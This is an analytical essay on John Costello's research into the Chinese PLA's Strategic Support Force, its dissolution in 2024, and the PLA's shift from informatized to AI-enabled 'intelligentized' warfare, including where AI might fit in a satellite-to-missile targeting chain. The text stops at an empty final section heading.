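# John Costello on the Chinese Military's Shift from Informatized to Intelligentized Warfare

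## Costello's work on the Strategic Support Force and how it was done

John Costello is an American analyst of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese Communist Party's military. In papers published from 2016 on, alone and with co-authors, he worked out how the PLA organizes the units that run its satellites, break into foreign computer networks, and jam enemy radar and radio. From December 2015 to April 2024, most of those units belonged to a single organization, the Strategic Support Force (SSF).

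Since the 1990s the PLA has pursued "informatization", which means building information technology into the whole force. Its officers now speak of a further stage, "intelligentization", in which artificial intelligence is used in command, intelligence and weapons. Military AI needs data, sensors, networks and researchers, and the SSF held many of the PLA's. Costello wrote far more about organization and information than about AI, so his work bears on the shift mostly indirectly, by identifying who held the resources that AI would need.

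### The analyst and the papers

Costello served in the US Navy, worked as an analyst at the National Security Agency, and learned Mandarin at the Defense Language Institute. He then studied Chinese cyber espionage at the research firm Defense Group Inc. and, as a fellow with the majority staff of the House oversight committee, helped investigate the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management. He later worked at the security company Flashpoint and the think tank New America. After co-writing his main study of the SSF, he became director of the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans in the Department of Homeland Security's National Protection and Programs Directorate, a post he held by October 2018.

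Costello's first article on the force, *The Strategic Support Force* (2016), appeared in February 2016 in *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. The force had been founded only weeks earlier, and Costello had little to go on except official statements and the remarks of Chinese military commentators, above all the naval officer Yin Zhuo, who sat on the PLA's expert committee for cybersecurity. By December, in a second article, *The Strategic Support Force: Update and Overview* (2016), Costello judged that enough had surfaced for a basic understanding of the force's structure and units. The same issue of *China Brief* (2016) carried an article on quantum technologies that he wrote with Elsa Kania, an analyst who had also testified to a congressional commission on the PLA's unmanned systems and military AI. In March 2017 the two described in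 *The Diplomat* what had become of the PLA's Informatization Department, the office that had driven the modernization of the military's information systems.

Costello's fullest accounts of the Strategic Support Force date from 2018. In February, Costello (2018) gave testimony titled *China's Strategic Support Force* to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. That summer he and Kania published an article in the *Cyber Defense Review*. In October, Costello and McReynolds (2018) published the monograph *China's Strategic Support Force* with the National Defense University in Washington. Joe McReynolds, a specialist in Chinese network warfare, had founded the China Cyber and Intelligence Studies Institute with Costello. Costello and McReynolds (2019) reissued the monograph as a chapter of *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*. Kania and Costello wrote about the force again in a *Journal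 of Strategic Studies* article that went online in 2020. In China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), Costello and McReynolds looked back on the force after its dissolution.

The testimony is adapted from the monograph, and the 2019 chapter repeats the monograph, so a claim that appears in several of the listed works mostly comes from a single source.

### What the force was

Before 2015 the PLA divided its information units by task. The Third Department of the General Staff spied on foreign networks and intercepted signals, work the PLA calls technical reconnaissance. The Fourth Department attacked networks and ran electronic warfare, and the Informatization Department handled key parts of network defense. The General Armament Department launched and tracked satellites, while parts of the General Staff ran space-based reconnaissance, communications and navigation. The air force and the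 missile force each wanted the space mission for itself. According to Costello and McReynolds, PLA scholars had come to see this structure, rather than technology, as the main obstacle to modernization.

Xi Jinping inaugurated the SSF on December 31, 2015, as part of a reorganization that dissolved the four old general departments and set up five theater commands, regional headquarters that run joint operations. Costello's first article gave the new force a political purpose as well as a military one, since taking the most advanced units out of the army-dominated General Staff reduced the army's power. In the monograph, he and McReynolds emphasized instead that the PLA wanted space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare in one force because it expected particular combined missions to decide future wars. They treated efficiency as a side benefit. They also argued that the SSF's designers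 modeled it on US Strategic Command, based on Costello's conversations with a PLA source who, they say, had direct knowledge of the reasoning behind the reforms.

The SSF had two branches. The Space Systems Department held the launch centers, the tracking stations and ships, and the units that ran reconnaissance, communications and Beidou navigation satellites. The Network Systems Department grew out of the Third Department and added network-attack and electronic-warfare units from the Fourth. The SSF also took over the 311 Base, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, though Costello and McReynolds could not establish where it belonged in the force's structure. Both branches had the same grade as the SSF's Staff Department, which limited the staff's authority over them because an organization's grade in the PLA determines whom it may command.

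The SSF had two roles. The first, strategic information support, was to supply the rest of the PLA with reconnaissance, early warning, navigation and communications. General Gao Jin, the SSF's first commander, called this an "information umbrella" over the other services. The second, strategic information operations, was to use space, cyber, electronic and psychological means to paralyze an enemy's command system early in a war. These roles matched the branches only loosely, because the cyber branch also collected a great deal of intelligence that other forces needed. In his testimony, Costello added a third function, force development, meaning that the SSF had to build and train its own units as well as use them.

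That third function set the SSF apart from the rest of the reform. The PLA's slogan for the new system was "CMC leads, theaters fight, and services build". The CMC is the Central Military Commission, the Party body under Xi that commands the armed forces. Under this system, an ordinary service trains and equips units, then hands them to a theater command for operations. The SSF did both jobs and answered directly to the CMC, as did the Rocket Force with its nuclear missiles. Costello had predicted this in February 2016 because he thought theater commanders were unlikely to get authority over strategic cyber units or satellites. Part of the later evidence is that Costello and McReynolds found no SSF headquarters under the theater commands, though they confirmed headquarters there for the army, navy and air force. They allowed that such SSF elements might exist undiscovered.

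The force never handled all of the PLA's information work. The Joint Staff Department under the CMC kept all-source intelligence analysis, and the services and theater commands kept their own cyber and electronic warfare units for regional and battlefield use.

### Reading an army through its paperwork

Costello and McReynolds described Xi's few public remarks on the SSF as "almost comically circumspect". The PLA also conceals its units' identities in public documents by using five-digit numbers called Military Unit Cover Designators. But the units still have to hire builders, buy medical equipment, recruit graduate students and publish research, and each activity leaves a record. Costello and McReynolds collected hundreds of tenders, contracts, articles and research papers and worked through them roughly as follows.

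1. They looked for details that survive a change of name: street addresses, telephone numbers, key personnel.
2. Where an old unit name and a new one shared such details, they treated the two as possibly the same organization. A cluster of matches made the identification firm.
3. They checked the cover number. The PLA gave the SSF the block from 32001 to 32099, which lies between the CMC's block (31001 to 31999) and that of the ground forces (32100 upward). A number in the SSF block places a unit in the SSF even when its name reveals nothing.
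4. They used the number as a clock. A fresh one generally meant that the PLA had reviewed and settled the unit's structure, grade and chain of command. An old one suggested that more changes were coming.
5. They read older Chinese and Western literature on the predecessor units to learn what the renamed ones did, and set the result beside official statements and PLA strategy texts.

Costello and McReynolds concluded that the headquarters of the old Fourth Department had become the Network-Electronic Bureau of the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which probably oversees cyber and electronic warfare across the whole PLA. The Fourth Department's headquarters was known to be at 226 North Middle Fourth Ring Road, in Beijing's Haidian district. In December 2016 a decorating company announced a contract with Unit 31003 at that address. In June 2017 a tender appeared for refurbishing housing that belonged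 to a "Network-Electronic Bureau" at the same address. The number 31003 falls in the block of unit numbers used by the CMC, not the SSF.

The finding corrected an earlier idea that the Fourth Department would enter the SSF as a third branch beside space and cyber. They note, citing Costello's December 2016 article, that this had once seemed plausible. Parts of the department did join the SSF, including the 54th Research Institute, which develops electronic and network countermeasures, and at least some of the jamming brigades. The department's academy went to the National University of Defense Technology.

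The evidence for the transfer of individual units is weaker for the Third Department. The Network Systems Department kept the Third Department's headquarters, location and division into bureaus, and a co-author of a 2017 research paper gave his affiliation as the Fifth Bureau of the "Strategic Support Force Third Department". But Costello and McReynolds describe only three of the twelve bureaus as fully confirmed to have moved, and their list of units marks only the Seventh as transferred and the other eleven as "assessed". They attribute this to incomplete public data rather than an incomplete move, which is probably right, given how much else moved together. Still, a good part of the cyber branch's roster is inferred from the overall pattern of transfers.

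Some identifications relied on a single officer's career. The bureau that ran the General Staff's reconnaissance satellites is listed under the SSF largely because its chief, Zhou Zhixin, appeared in April 2016 as head of "a certain bureau" there.

### "Bricks, not clay"

Costello and McReynolds call the pattern they found "bricks, not clay" because the PLA built the SSF from existing organizations, which it kept mostly whole but renamed, rearranged and placed under new superiors. From this they infer that most of the units kept their old work, which they openly label an assumption. The assumption matters a great deal because almost nobody outside China could observe what the Network Systems Department did in 2017, whereas researchers had been writing about the Third Department for years. If the units' work stayed the same, those earlier descriptions still apply.

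The assumption has held up fairly well. Joel Wuthnow's *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (2025), written after the force was dissolved, describes its space and cyber units as "the same people conducting the same missions from the same locations". Wuthnow works at the university that published Costello and McReynolds's monograph and cites them throughout, so this is more informed agreement than an independent test. However, he rejects their later explanation of why the SSF was dissolved.

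From the start, some units had no identifiable predecessor, so analysts had only scattered traces of the units themselves to work from. For example, a "35th Base" appeared in Wuhan under cover number 32020, apparently managing military Beidou satellites and some mapping work, although the highest base number known until then was 33.

### How far the evidence reaches

Documents proved a better guide than informed commentary to which units belonged where. In February 2016, relying on Yin Zhuo and others, Costello expected the SSF to absorb most of the General Staff's intelligence department and all of the Informatization Department. A year later, he and Kania reported in The Diplomat that only one Informatization unit, its satellite communications station, seemed to have moved, and they warned that the data were too scarce to say where many functions had gone. By the time of the monograph,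 it was clear that the intelligence department had stayed with the Joint Staff and lost only its satellite reconnaissance bureau.

Even so, the account goes out of date quickly. The October 2018 monograph places the Information Support Base, which runs and defends the PLA's networks, under the Joint Staff. In China Brief in 2024, Costello and McReynolds wrote that the base moved to the SSF during a smaller reorganization between 2017 and 2019, so the move may have happened before the monograph went to press.

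Outsiders also have trouble checking the work. The monograph's first note offers the sources on specific units only to "qualified researchers upon request". And the field is small. The Jamestown Foundation's *The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force Update 2019* (2019) calls the picture that foreign analysts had built from Chinese sources "coherent, albeit incomplete", but at least three of the six publications it cites for that picture are Costello's own.

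It is much harder to tell how well the units worked together. In 2018 Costello and McReynolds judged the merger of cyber spying with cyber attack to be "notional" so far, mostly a matter of new names, and admitted that it was unclear how foreigners would measure any deeper integration. In 2024 they wrote that the expected gains from joining space and cyber had failed to appear. They again relied on structural evidence, noting that the SSF seems never to have created bases or mid-level headquarters at the grade where the two branches would have worked side by side. They said nothing about actual operations except that these "remain opaque". Their negative verdict is reasonable, but it is based on the organization chart, as the earlier hopes were.

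Addresses, tenders and cover numbers reveal little about software. Costello and McReynolds cite the 2017 paper with the Fifth Bureau byline, "Pretreatment Method for Intelligent Analysis of Battlefield Situational Data", only for that byline, as proof that the Third Department's name remained in use inside the SSF. The paper also shows that someone in a bureau that intercepts signals was working on how to prepare battlefield data for automated analysis. Such records would not show whether the method worked on real data or whether any PLA headquarters ever used it.

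## What informatized and intelligentized warfare mean

Informatization and intelligentization are programs that prepare the PLA for informatized and intelligentized warfare, respectively. Writers often switch between the programs and the kinds of warfare, which causes part of the confusion over where AI fits. Translation adds to the confusion because English texts also use "informationized", "intelligent" and "smart" for the same Chinese terms.

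### Two lessons from the Gulf War

Costello and McReynolds trace the PLA's interest in informatized warfare to the 1991 Gulf War. One lesson Chinese planners drew from it was that a military could gain overwhelming superiority by spreading information technology through its whole force. A country's progress in informatizing both its civilian life and its army therefore became a matter of national security. The PLA began to study what Americans call network-centric warfare, in which linked sensors, headquarters and weapons share information. PLA writers paid particular attention to satellites, and judged how informatized a war was by its use of space-based C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance).

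The other lesson was that US forces had come to depend on this technology, and an enemy could exploit that. A weaker military might "overcome the superior with the inferior" by attacking a few critical points in space, computer networks and the electromagnetic spectrum.

The PLA acted on both lessons. By the end of the 2000s, it had regional Beidou navigation satellites, surveillance satellites and communications relays, which together formed an initial C4ISR system for finding and striking targets near China. In January 2007, it destroyed an obsolete satellite with a missile, and by 2009 its electronic warfare units had a basic ability to disrupt US navigation and C4ISR satellites.

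Neither lesson includes a point at which informatization is finished. In their March 2017 article in The Diplomat, Kania and Costello called the concept "infamously amorphous" and took it to mean the comprehensive integration of information technology into the PLA and an improved ability to use information. An inspector can check the integration by counting terminals and mapping cables, but the ability to use information can always improve. Whether the PLA can be said to have completed informatization therefore depends heavily on which half of the definition the speaker means.

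### Had the PLA built its networks by 2017?

Kania and Costello sought to explain why the reformers had just shrunk the Informatization Department even though informatization was central to everything the PLA wanted to do.

1. The department had been the program's single champion. Modernization was slow and painful, and only a very powerful office could push through large infrastructure projects and merge separate systems.
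2. The reformers renamed the department, cut it down and dispersed its work. Its successor, the Information and Communications Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, kept high-level command and control. The SSF took on at least part of information support, and the Equipment Development Department took the research institutes. Dong Xiaobo, a deputy director of both the old office and the new bureau, described a change from informatizing the whole force to ensuring strategic command and communications.
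3. The reforms aimed at a joint force, and services cannot fight jointly without communications and intelligence systems that already work together. China's leaders would probably not have begun without a solid technical foundation.
4. The leaders therefore had enough confidence in the PLA's institutions to do without a central champion. The large-scale construction was probably complete, and a new phase, which would use AI, was starting.

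They worded the conclusion cautiously: the changes "may indicate" completion and "could signify" a new phase.

The article rightly rejects the rival interpretation that the PLA had repudiated informatization. The department's main tasks continued under other offices, and Chinese leaders have kept informatization among the PLA's goals ever since.

Another explanation, that the Informatization Department shrank as part of a wider reorganization, is harder to dismiss. According to Wuthnow, Xi's reformers broke up the general departments partly to replace corruption-prone power centers with smaller offices. The Informatization Department belonged to the General Staff, so it might well have shrunk whether or not its networks were ready. Its shrinking alone is therefore weak evidence about their readiness.

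The point about joint operations is stronger, and it fits the view of the PLA scholars who blamed structure rather than technology for holding back modernization. But it depends on the leaders' beliefs having been correct. They could also have reorganized the PLA partly to get the working networks it still lacked.

Later Chinese statements suggest that the PLA still had much to do to informatize. In July 2019 the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's National Defense in the New Era* described the PLA as "in urgent need of improving its informationization". In November 2020 Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, called its informatized development "not sufficient", according to a translation in the Pekingnology newsletter article *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. Wuthnow also cites a PLA senior colonel who wanted the Information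 Support Force, created in April 2024 to run the military's networks, to deal with the enduring problems of incompatible software and hardware and poor information sharing among units. The new force also gave network management a more senior commander than before, which is evidence against the idea that the PLA had outgrown the need for a strong central office.

These complaints should be discounted somewhat, since an officer who wants a new force to succeed has reason to dwell on the faults it should fix. They are also compatible with a narrower version of the 2017 claim, because the PLA could have its cables, terminals and satellites in place while an army unit's software still could not read a navy unit's data. Kania, writing alone three months later in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* (Chinese for "digitalization"), made roughly this distinction, reporting that the PLA had succeeded in putting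 information technology into its platforms, had progressed "gradually" toward integrating them, and still sought deeper fusion of sensors and systems across the services and theater commands. The sounder account is that construction was probably well advanced by 2017 but integration was not.

### Wang Kebin's three stages

Kania and Costello took their idea of a new phase from Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed the Informatization Department. Wang divided China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networkization and intelligentization, and said the country had reached the third stage. Roughly, a military first puts digital technology into its equipment, then connects the equipment, then uses machines to help interpret the data they share. Kania and Costello described intelligentization as part of informatization, its third stage and the culmination of decades of work. They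 expected it to bring AI, big data and cloud computing into the PLA's C4ISR.

In this scheme, AI serves to make better use of information, as radios and cables did before it. Each stage relies on the one before, because software cannot analyze data that has not been digitized or that the network does not deliver.

Wang's scheme is weaker evidence of a military plan for AI than it may seem. Kania cites it to an article Wang published in the journal *China Military Science* in 2015, before the SSF existed and before AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016 set off a wave of PLA interest in AI. Wang's terms were also ordinary government language. The *Outline of the National Informatization Development Strategy* (2016), issued by the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council, described informatization as "characterized by digitization, networking and smartification".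 "Smartification" is another translation of the word that Kania and Costello render as "intelligentization". As the head of an informatization department, Wang also had an obvious interest in treating AI as part of informatization.

### Kania's stage "beyond informatization"

In the June 2017 article, Kania called intelligentized warfare "a stage beyond informatization" that would require deeper changes in how the PLA builds its forces. In the same paragraph, Kania repeated Wang's scheme and called intelligentization the "final stage". These descriptions fit together poorly, since the final stage of informatization cannot also lie beyond it. Kania (2018) removed the ambiguity in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, writing that the PLA was building on informatization but sought intelligentization as the next stage of modernization beyond it.

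Kania had reasons for treating the shift as a break. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, expected AI to change the PLA's units, equipment and style of operations enough to cause a military revolution. Influential PLA strategists took AlphaGo's victories as proof that a machine could handle complex strategy and might surpass human commanders at it. In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department called for the use of AI in command and decision-making. PLA researchers closely studied Deep Green, an American military research program meant to predict how a battle would develop and compare a commander's options.

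Some Chinese writers went further and anticipated a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat would move too fast for human thought. AI would then take over part of the commander's judgment, a much larger change than giving commanders better information.

PLA commanders already use information systems to bypass the chain of command and direct units far below them, a practice known as "skip-echelon command". Kania also argued that leaders with so little trust in their subordinates may find AI attractive as a way around them, and may in time rely on it more than on human judgment. This is Kania's inference, not declared PLA policy. Leaders who distrust their officers may be just as reluctant to trust software whose workings they cannot follow. Kania allowed that the PLA might adopt human-machine teams much like the American ones, and described its work on AI in 2017 as early speculation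 and experimentation.

Like Kania, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) of the research organization CNA describe a distinct kind of war. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, they draw on Chinese articles to describe the PLA's concept as a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

### Official wording up to 2026

China's official texts first presented the two kinds of warfare as a sequence and later as overlapping. The 2015 defense white paper described war as evolving toward informatization. The 2019 edition still described war as evolving "towards informationized warfare", but added that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, highlights this change. The Chinese word for "intelligent" here is *zhinenghua*, which Kania translates as "intelligentized", as the Jamestown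 Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* shows.

In late 2020 the leadership made this overlap policy. The Party's proposal for the 2021–2025 five-year plan called on the PLA to pursue mechanization (the older program of equipping the force with modern machines), informatization and intelligentization together. Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the CMC, explained that modernization should be "mechanization-based, informatization-led and intelligentization-directed", in Pekingnology's translation. The PLA was therefore to start on AI without waiting to finish informatization. An article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, cited Syria, where cheap pickup trucks and stealth aircraft had fought in the same war.

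On the day Xu's explanation appeared, the Defense Ministry declared mechanization "basically accomplished". According to the white paper published only sixteen months earlier, it was not, but the official deadline was 2020. Such announcements probably depend as much on deadlines as on the state of the equipment, so an official date for the end of informatization, if one is ever announced, will be weak evidence that the work is complete.

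The 2020 formula was still in use in December 2025. The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* lists the "integrated development" of all three programs as the PLA's public goal for 2027. The Pentagon treats intelligentization as a trend the PLA had already identified, and sees China's latest revision of its military strategy as a renewed focus on that trend rather than "a complete transformation of PLA thinking".

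Chinese statements now tend to mention the two kinds of warfare together without ranking them. A military spokesman did so when he described the 2027 goals, according to Defence Blog's *China vows to accelerate PLA modernization by 2027*. A *PLA Daily* article on how to win "informationized and intelligentized warfare" did the same. Chinascope had published a summary of that article by April 2026, titled *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*.

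The PLA's main operational concept also mixes informatized and intelligentized warfare. Under "Multi-Domain Precision Warfare", which PLA writers have discussed since 2021, a joint force would use networked C4ISR to find weak points in the US military's operational system and strike them. AI and big data would speed up the analysis. Much of the concept applies the two Gulf War lessons, with AI added.

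### A program that recommends targets

Whether AI completes informatization or replaces it matters when analysts try to predict what the PLA will be able to do.

Chinese theorists regard turning targeting data into sets of targets for commanders as a crucial use of AI, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington. For example, a program could take in satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals from several services, work out which reports concern the same ship, and give a commander a ranked list of targets.

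In Wang's scheme, the program is a late product of informatization. An analyst judging whether it will work should ask whether the services' data formats match, whether the links stay up and whether units share what they see. If intelligentized warfare is instead a new kind of war, it matters more whether the commander examines the list before approving it and whether the PLA has changed its training and doctrine to suit the faster pace.

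The two views also lead to different forecasts. The problems the senior colonel described will hold back Chinese military AI if it depends on finished networks, but if AI marks a fresh start, the PLA may be able to bypass some of its old weaknesses. The December 2020 *PLA Daily* article leans toward the more hopeful view. According to the article, informatization has caused an "information explosion", in which true and false data pile up faster than people can sort them, and AI offers a way to deal with it. Wu also thought the PLA was less far behind technologically in this military revolution than in the earlier ones led by the West.

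Wang's order is the better guide for the target program. AI can sort many reports and may reconcile some that arrive in different formats, but it cannot use a report that a unit never sent. If the navy doesn't share its radar tracks, the commander may get a list that looks complete but is missing half the ships. An enemy can cause the same failure by jamming the links, so the program has the same dependence that the PLA noticed in US forces in 1991.

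Some of the benefit may not require AI. Wuthnow reports that the senior colonel wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent considering operations, and that integrating the networks would reverse the ratio, though the figures are suspiciously neat.

A poorly informatized military could use a drone that recognizes a vehicle with its own camera and attacks without contacting anyone, because such a drone needs very little network. The idea of a new kind of warfare fits this drone better. In the *PLA Daily* article, intelligentization covers both unmanned craft that move step by step from human control to full autonomy and upgrades to the systems that gather, transmit and process information. In 2017 Kania and Costello were writing about the upgrades. They expected AI to work inside the PLA's C4ISR, where it could be no better than the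 sensors and links that supplied it.

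## Data, satellites and research: what the Strategic Support Force supplied

Until April 2024, the SSF owned most of the sensors that a Chinese AI system would need to find distant targets, and many of the links that carried their data. Costello and McReynolds cover this under the heading "strategic information support", where they identify who collected, passed on and interpreted the data but do not discuss AI.

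### What the SSF collected

The SSF brought together satellites that photograph the earth, image it by radar, or pick up electronic emissions, along with the Third Department's long-range listening stations and the Fourth Department's equipment for detecting enemy signals. Costello and McReynolds thought a single owner could notice gaps in coverage and buy equipment to fill them. But they warned that the benefit would depend on merging the technical systems, data and procedures, which a change of command does not do by itself. The units that formed the Space Systems Department arrived with their own plans, data sources and infrastructure.

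The theater commands kept drones, surveillance aircraft and coastal radars. These mostly cover their own regions and give too little warning of a threat far out at sea, so the theaters needed the SSF's satellites. The SSF also ran the military side of Beidou, which lets ships, aircraft and missiles fix their positions without the American GPS. It ran the communications satellites that relay data to and from distant units, and supplied maps, weather reports and ocean data.

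Long observation of foreign ships and aircraft also lets a military build "identifiers", such as the characteristics of a particular radar, the heat a vessel gives off, or its appearance from above. Other units can then compare new sightings with these records. Costello and McReynolds expected the SSF to lead this work because satellites have more chances to observe than ground sensors. They were writing about intelligence work, not machine learning, but engineers training a recognition program need much the same thing, a large file of images and signals, each labeled with the right ship's name. This file may have been the most useful thing the SSF had to offer military AI.

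### Collection and analysis

The PLA has long distinguished technical reconnaissance, or collecting information by technical means in direct support of operations, from "intelligence" (*qingbao*), or weighing all sources to help commanders decide. The reform split the two between organizations. The SSF took national-level technical reconnaissance, while the Joint Staff Department's Intelligence Bureau, which grew out of the General Staff's Second Department, kept all-source analysis and human intelligence. Each theater command also has an intelligence bureau, which analyzes its own region and reports to the Joint Staff.

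The boundary between collection and interpretation is blurred in practice, since an analyst who decides that a gray shape is an American destroyer has already done some interpreting. Software that recognizes the destroyer would probably belong to the collectors, while software that compares the sighting with an agent's report would belong to the Joint Staff and depend on data from the SSF.

### From a satellite image to a missile

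Costello and McReynolds write that long-range conventional strike relied on the SSF from detection to damage assessment. In a hypothetical strike, a Chinese satellite photographs a destroyer east of Taiwan, and a missile unit on the mainland has orders to sink it. AI could help at several steps.

1. A reconnaissance satellite photographs the sea. Software on board could discard the empty water and keep only the frames that contain ships, which would help when the satellite has little time or bandwidth to reach the ground.
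2. The satellite sends the image down, either directly or through a relay satellite.
3. An analyst, or a recognition program, finds the ship and compares it with the identifiers on file.
4. Other sensors pick up the ship's radar. A program could classify the signal and work out whether it comes from the ship in the image.
5. Intelligence staff combine these reports with others, and a commander chooses the target. Software could rank the options.
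6. A communications network carries the coordinates to the missile unit, which fires.
7. The missile uses Beidou to navigate. Because the ship keeps moving, the earlier steps have to repeat quickly enough to supply a fresh position.
8. A satellite photographs the area again, and a program could compare the images to estimate the damage.

Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*, a Brookings Institution commentary, concluded that China was probably exploring two of these uses: satellites that operate with less help from the ground, and software that identifies targets in satellite images. They wrote that AI could classify radar signals for the SSF, but did not report that the force had used it to do so.

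The table shows who held each link. It draws on Costello and McReynolds's accounts and, for the ground networks, also on Dahm (2024) in *A Disturbance in the Force*.

| Link | Before the 2015 reform | 2018 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching and tracking the satellite | General Armament Department | SSF, Space Systems Department | Aerospace Force |
| Taking the image | General Staff, Second Department | SSF, Space Systems Department | Aerospace Force |
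| Relaying it by satellite | General Staff, Informatization Department | SSF, Space Systems Department | Probably Information Support Force |
| Intercepting the ship's signals from the ground | General Staff, Third and Fourth Departments | SSF, Network Systems Department | Cyberspace Force |
| Combining all sources | General Staff, Second Department | Joint Staff Department and theater commands | Apparently unchanged |
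| Carrying the coordinates over ground networks | General Staff, Informatization Department | Joint Staff Department, then the SSF by 2019 | Information Support Force |
| Firing the missile | Second Artillery Force | Rocket Force | Rocket Force |
| Providing Beidou navigation | General Staff, First Department | SSF, Space Systems Department | Probably Aerospace Force |

The satellite entries in the last column are the least certain. In China Brief, Costello and McReynolds write that the navigation stations probably went to the Aerospace Force and the communications satellites probably went to the Information Support Force. Wuthnow thinks the Information Support Force may have both the communications and navigation satellites, but says this is unconfirmed. He also says Costello and McReynolds think this force handles navigation and mapping, but their China Brief article assigns the navigation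 and mapping stations to the Aerospace Force.

By 2019, the SSF held every link in the chain except the all-source analysis and the missile itself. Costello testified that the nuclear forces had no C4ISR system of their own and relied wholly on the SSF for reconnaissance, targeting and guidance. No other Chinese organization was as well placed to put the data from the whole chain into a common form.

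### How good is the evidence of AI work?

The evidence that the SSF developed or used AI is much thinner than the evidence that it held the data.

The force had engineers in at least four research institutes. The 54th worked on jamming and network attack, while the 56th, 57th and 58th had supported the Third Department's technical reconnaissance with research, development and "weaponization". Costello and McReynolds list all four as having moved to the Network Systems Department. Their sources include a list of examination subjects for graduate applicants to the 56th and, for the 57th, an elementary school's report on the opening of its 2017 spring games. These records don't mention AI. Lü Yueguang, a deputy director of the 54th, spoke publicly about the need to integrate the PLA's systems for joint operations. AI might help with that integration, but common data formats would too.

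Of the documents Costello cites in his testimony, the 2017 paper on preparing battlefield data for "intelligent analysis" is the closest to AI. It is evidence of interest in the problem, but not of a working system.

Purchases are better evidence. According to Nelson and Epstein, the SSF was responsible for more AI-related equipment contracts than any other PLA service, and it worked with companies to obtain technology for reconnaissance, target recognition, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, training and the prediction of equipment failures. They give no totals, so readers cannot tell how large the SSF's lead was, and a contract proves only that someone ordered a system. Still, their claim is plausible because the SSF's work produced more data than people could read.

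The contracts also suggest that the SSF bought much of its AI instead of inventing it. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Strategic Support Force* also said the force leaned heavily on civilian innovation, including AI development, so US technology restrictions could hurt it. Nelson and Epstein thought the National University of Defense Technology and the Academy of Military Science probably developed the PLA's decision-support software. The SSF would feed data into that software, and theater commands or the Joint Staff would make the decisions. They expected the SSF to be a significant adopter of AI but not the center of the PLA's AI innovation.

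Some had hoped the SSF would play a larger role. Kania (2017) wrote in The Diplomat that the SSF's path might be a "vital determinant" of the PLA's ability to innovate. Kania and Costello later wrote that the SSF "may also become a critical force for innovation". Both statements are forecasts about preparation for future warfare in general, not AI in particular. Costello and McReynolds saw a danger in concentrating talent in the SSF. If one force controlled the development of space, cyber and electronic warfare, the army, navy and air force might fail to develop the versions they needed for their own battles.

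Nelson and Epstein also pointed to the PLA's lack of combat experience, which leaves it short of "ground truth", or records of what actually happened that engineers can use to check a program's output. In the destroyer example, the PLA can train and test a recognition program without a war, because it can photograph American ships in peacetime and often learn which ship it has photographed. But it has no comparable record of how an American fleet behaves under missile attack, which a program would need to advise a commander on when to fire.

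### Why the PLA dissolved the SSF

Xi abolished the SSF on April 19, 2024, and Chinese official sources gave no reason. Dahm estimates that it may have had 200,000 to 250,000 people, up to an eighth of the active PLA.

In China Brief, Costello and McReynolds argued that the PLA had probably designed the SSF as a "transitional structure". In 2015 the scattered space and cyber units had no framework for standing alone as forces, and the cyber units in particular lacked middle levels of command. The SSF could house them until they matured. Costello and McReynolds thought the SSF's obvious faults were more likely deliberate than accidental, because the PLA did not fix them. The SSF's staff never gained a higher grade than the two branches it was supposed to direct. The PLA could have corrected that in its smaller reorganization of 2017 to 2019, but it built up the branches separately instead.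 When the network units joined the SSF in the same period, they became nearly a third branch instead of helping to connect the other two.

They acknowledged that scandal might have hastened the SSF's dissolution. In 2023 the SSF's commander, Ju Qiansheng, and its former chief of staff, Li Shangfu, who had become defense minister, reportedly came under investigation for corrupt procurement. The same year, US forces shot down a Chinese spy balloon over the United States, and Microsoft exposed Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure.

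Wuthnow rejects most of this. He writes that the PLA had never before created a major headquarters purely as a temporary arrangement, and that Xi's remarks at the founding suggested he wanted the SSF to last. The Joint Logistic Support Force, founded in 2016, had needed no parent organization to help it mature. He also argues against the corruption explanation. Li's offenses dated from his later job running weapons procurement, Ju reappeared without being charged, and Xi left the Rocket Force standing despite worse scandals. Wuthnow argues instead that the SSF had become a "bureaucratic nuisance" that added a layer of management, did little to coordinate the forces beneath it, and made it harder for Xi to see what they were doing. He accepts that the balloon may have mattered, because SSF leaders might have failed to tell top leaders about the program.

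Some of these objections are stronger than others. The lack of a precedent proves little, since the SSF itself had none. The comparison with logistics is also imperfect, because the PLA already had a General Logistics Department, while its space and cyber units came from several organizations. In their defense, Costello and McReynolds had suggested in 2018 that the arrangement might be transitional and that the PLA might later create something like the American functional commands, which provide a specialty such as space or cyber operations worldwide. In 2024 they described the new forces in those terms.

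But the same 2018 monograph is a much bigger problem for their later theory, because it gave combined missions as the main reason for creating the SSF. If that was right, the PLA did not plan for the branches to stay separate. The monograph also has an ordinary explanation for the odd grades, which is that the space launch bases already ranked so high that the department above them had to match the grade of the SSF's own staff. Wuthnow's account involves no hidden plan. He argues that reformers hoped the branches would cooperate, and removed the headquarters when it failed to achieve this. This seems likelier, although the evidence for it is also circumstantial. Dahm, writing a week after the announcement, thought that corruption, infighting and a search for efficiency might all have contributed.

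Both explanations start from the observation that the space and cyber branches remained largely separate. The SSF could therefore hold both the image of the destroyer and the recording of its radar without having a system to combine them.

### The three successor forces

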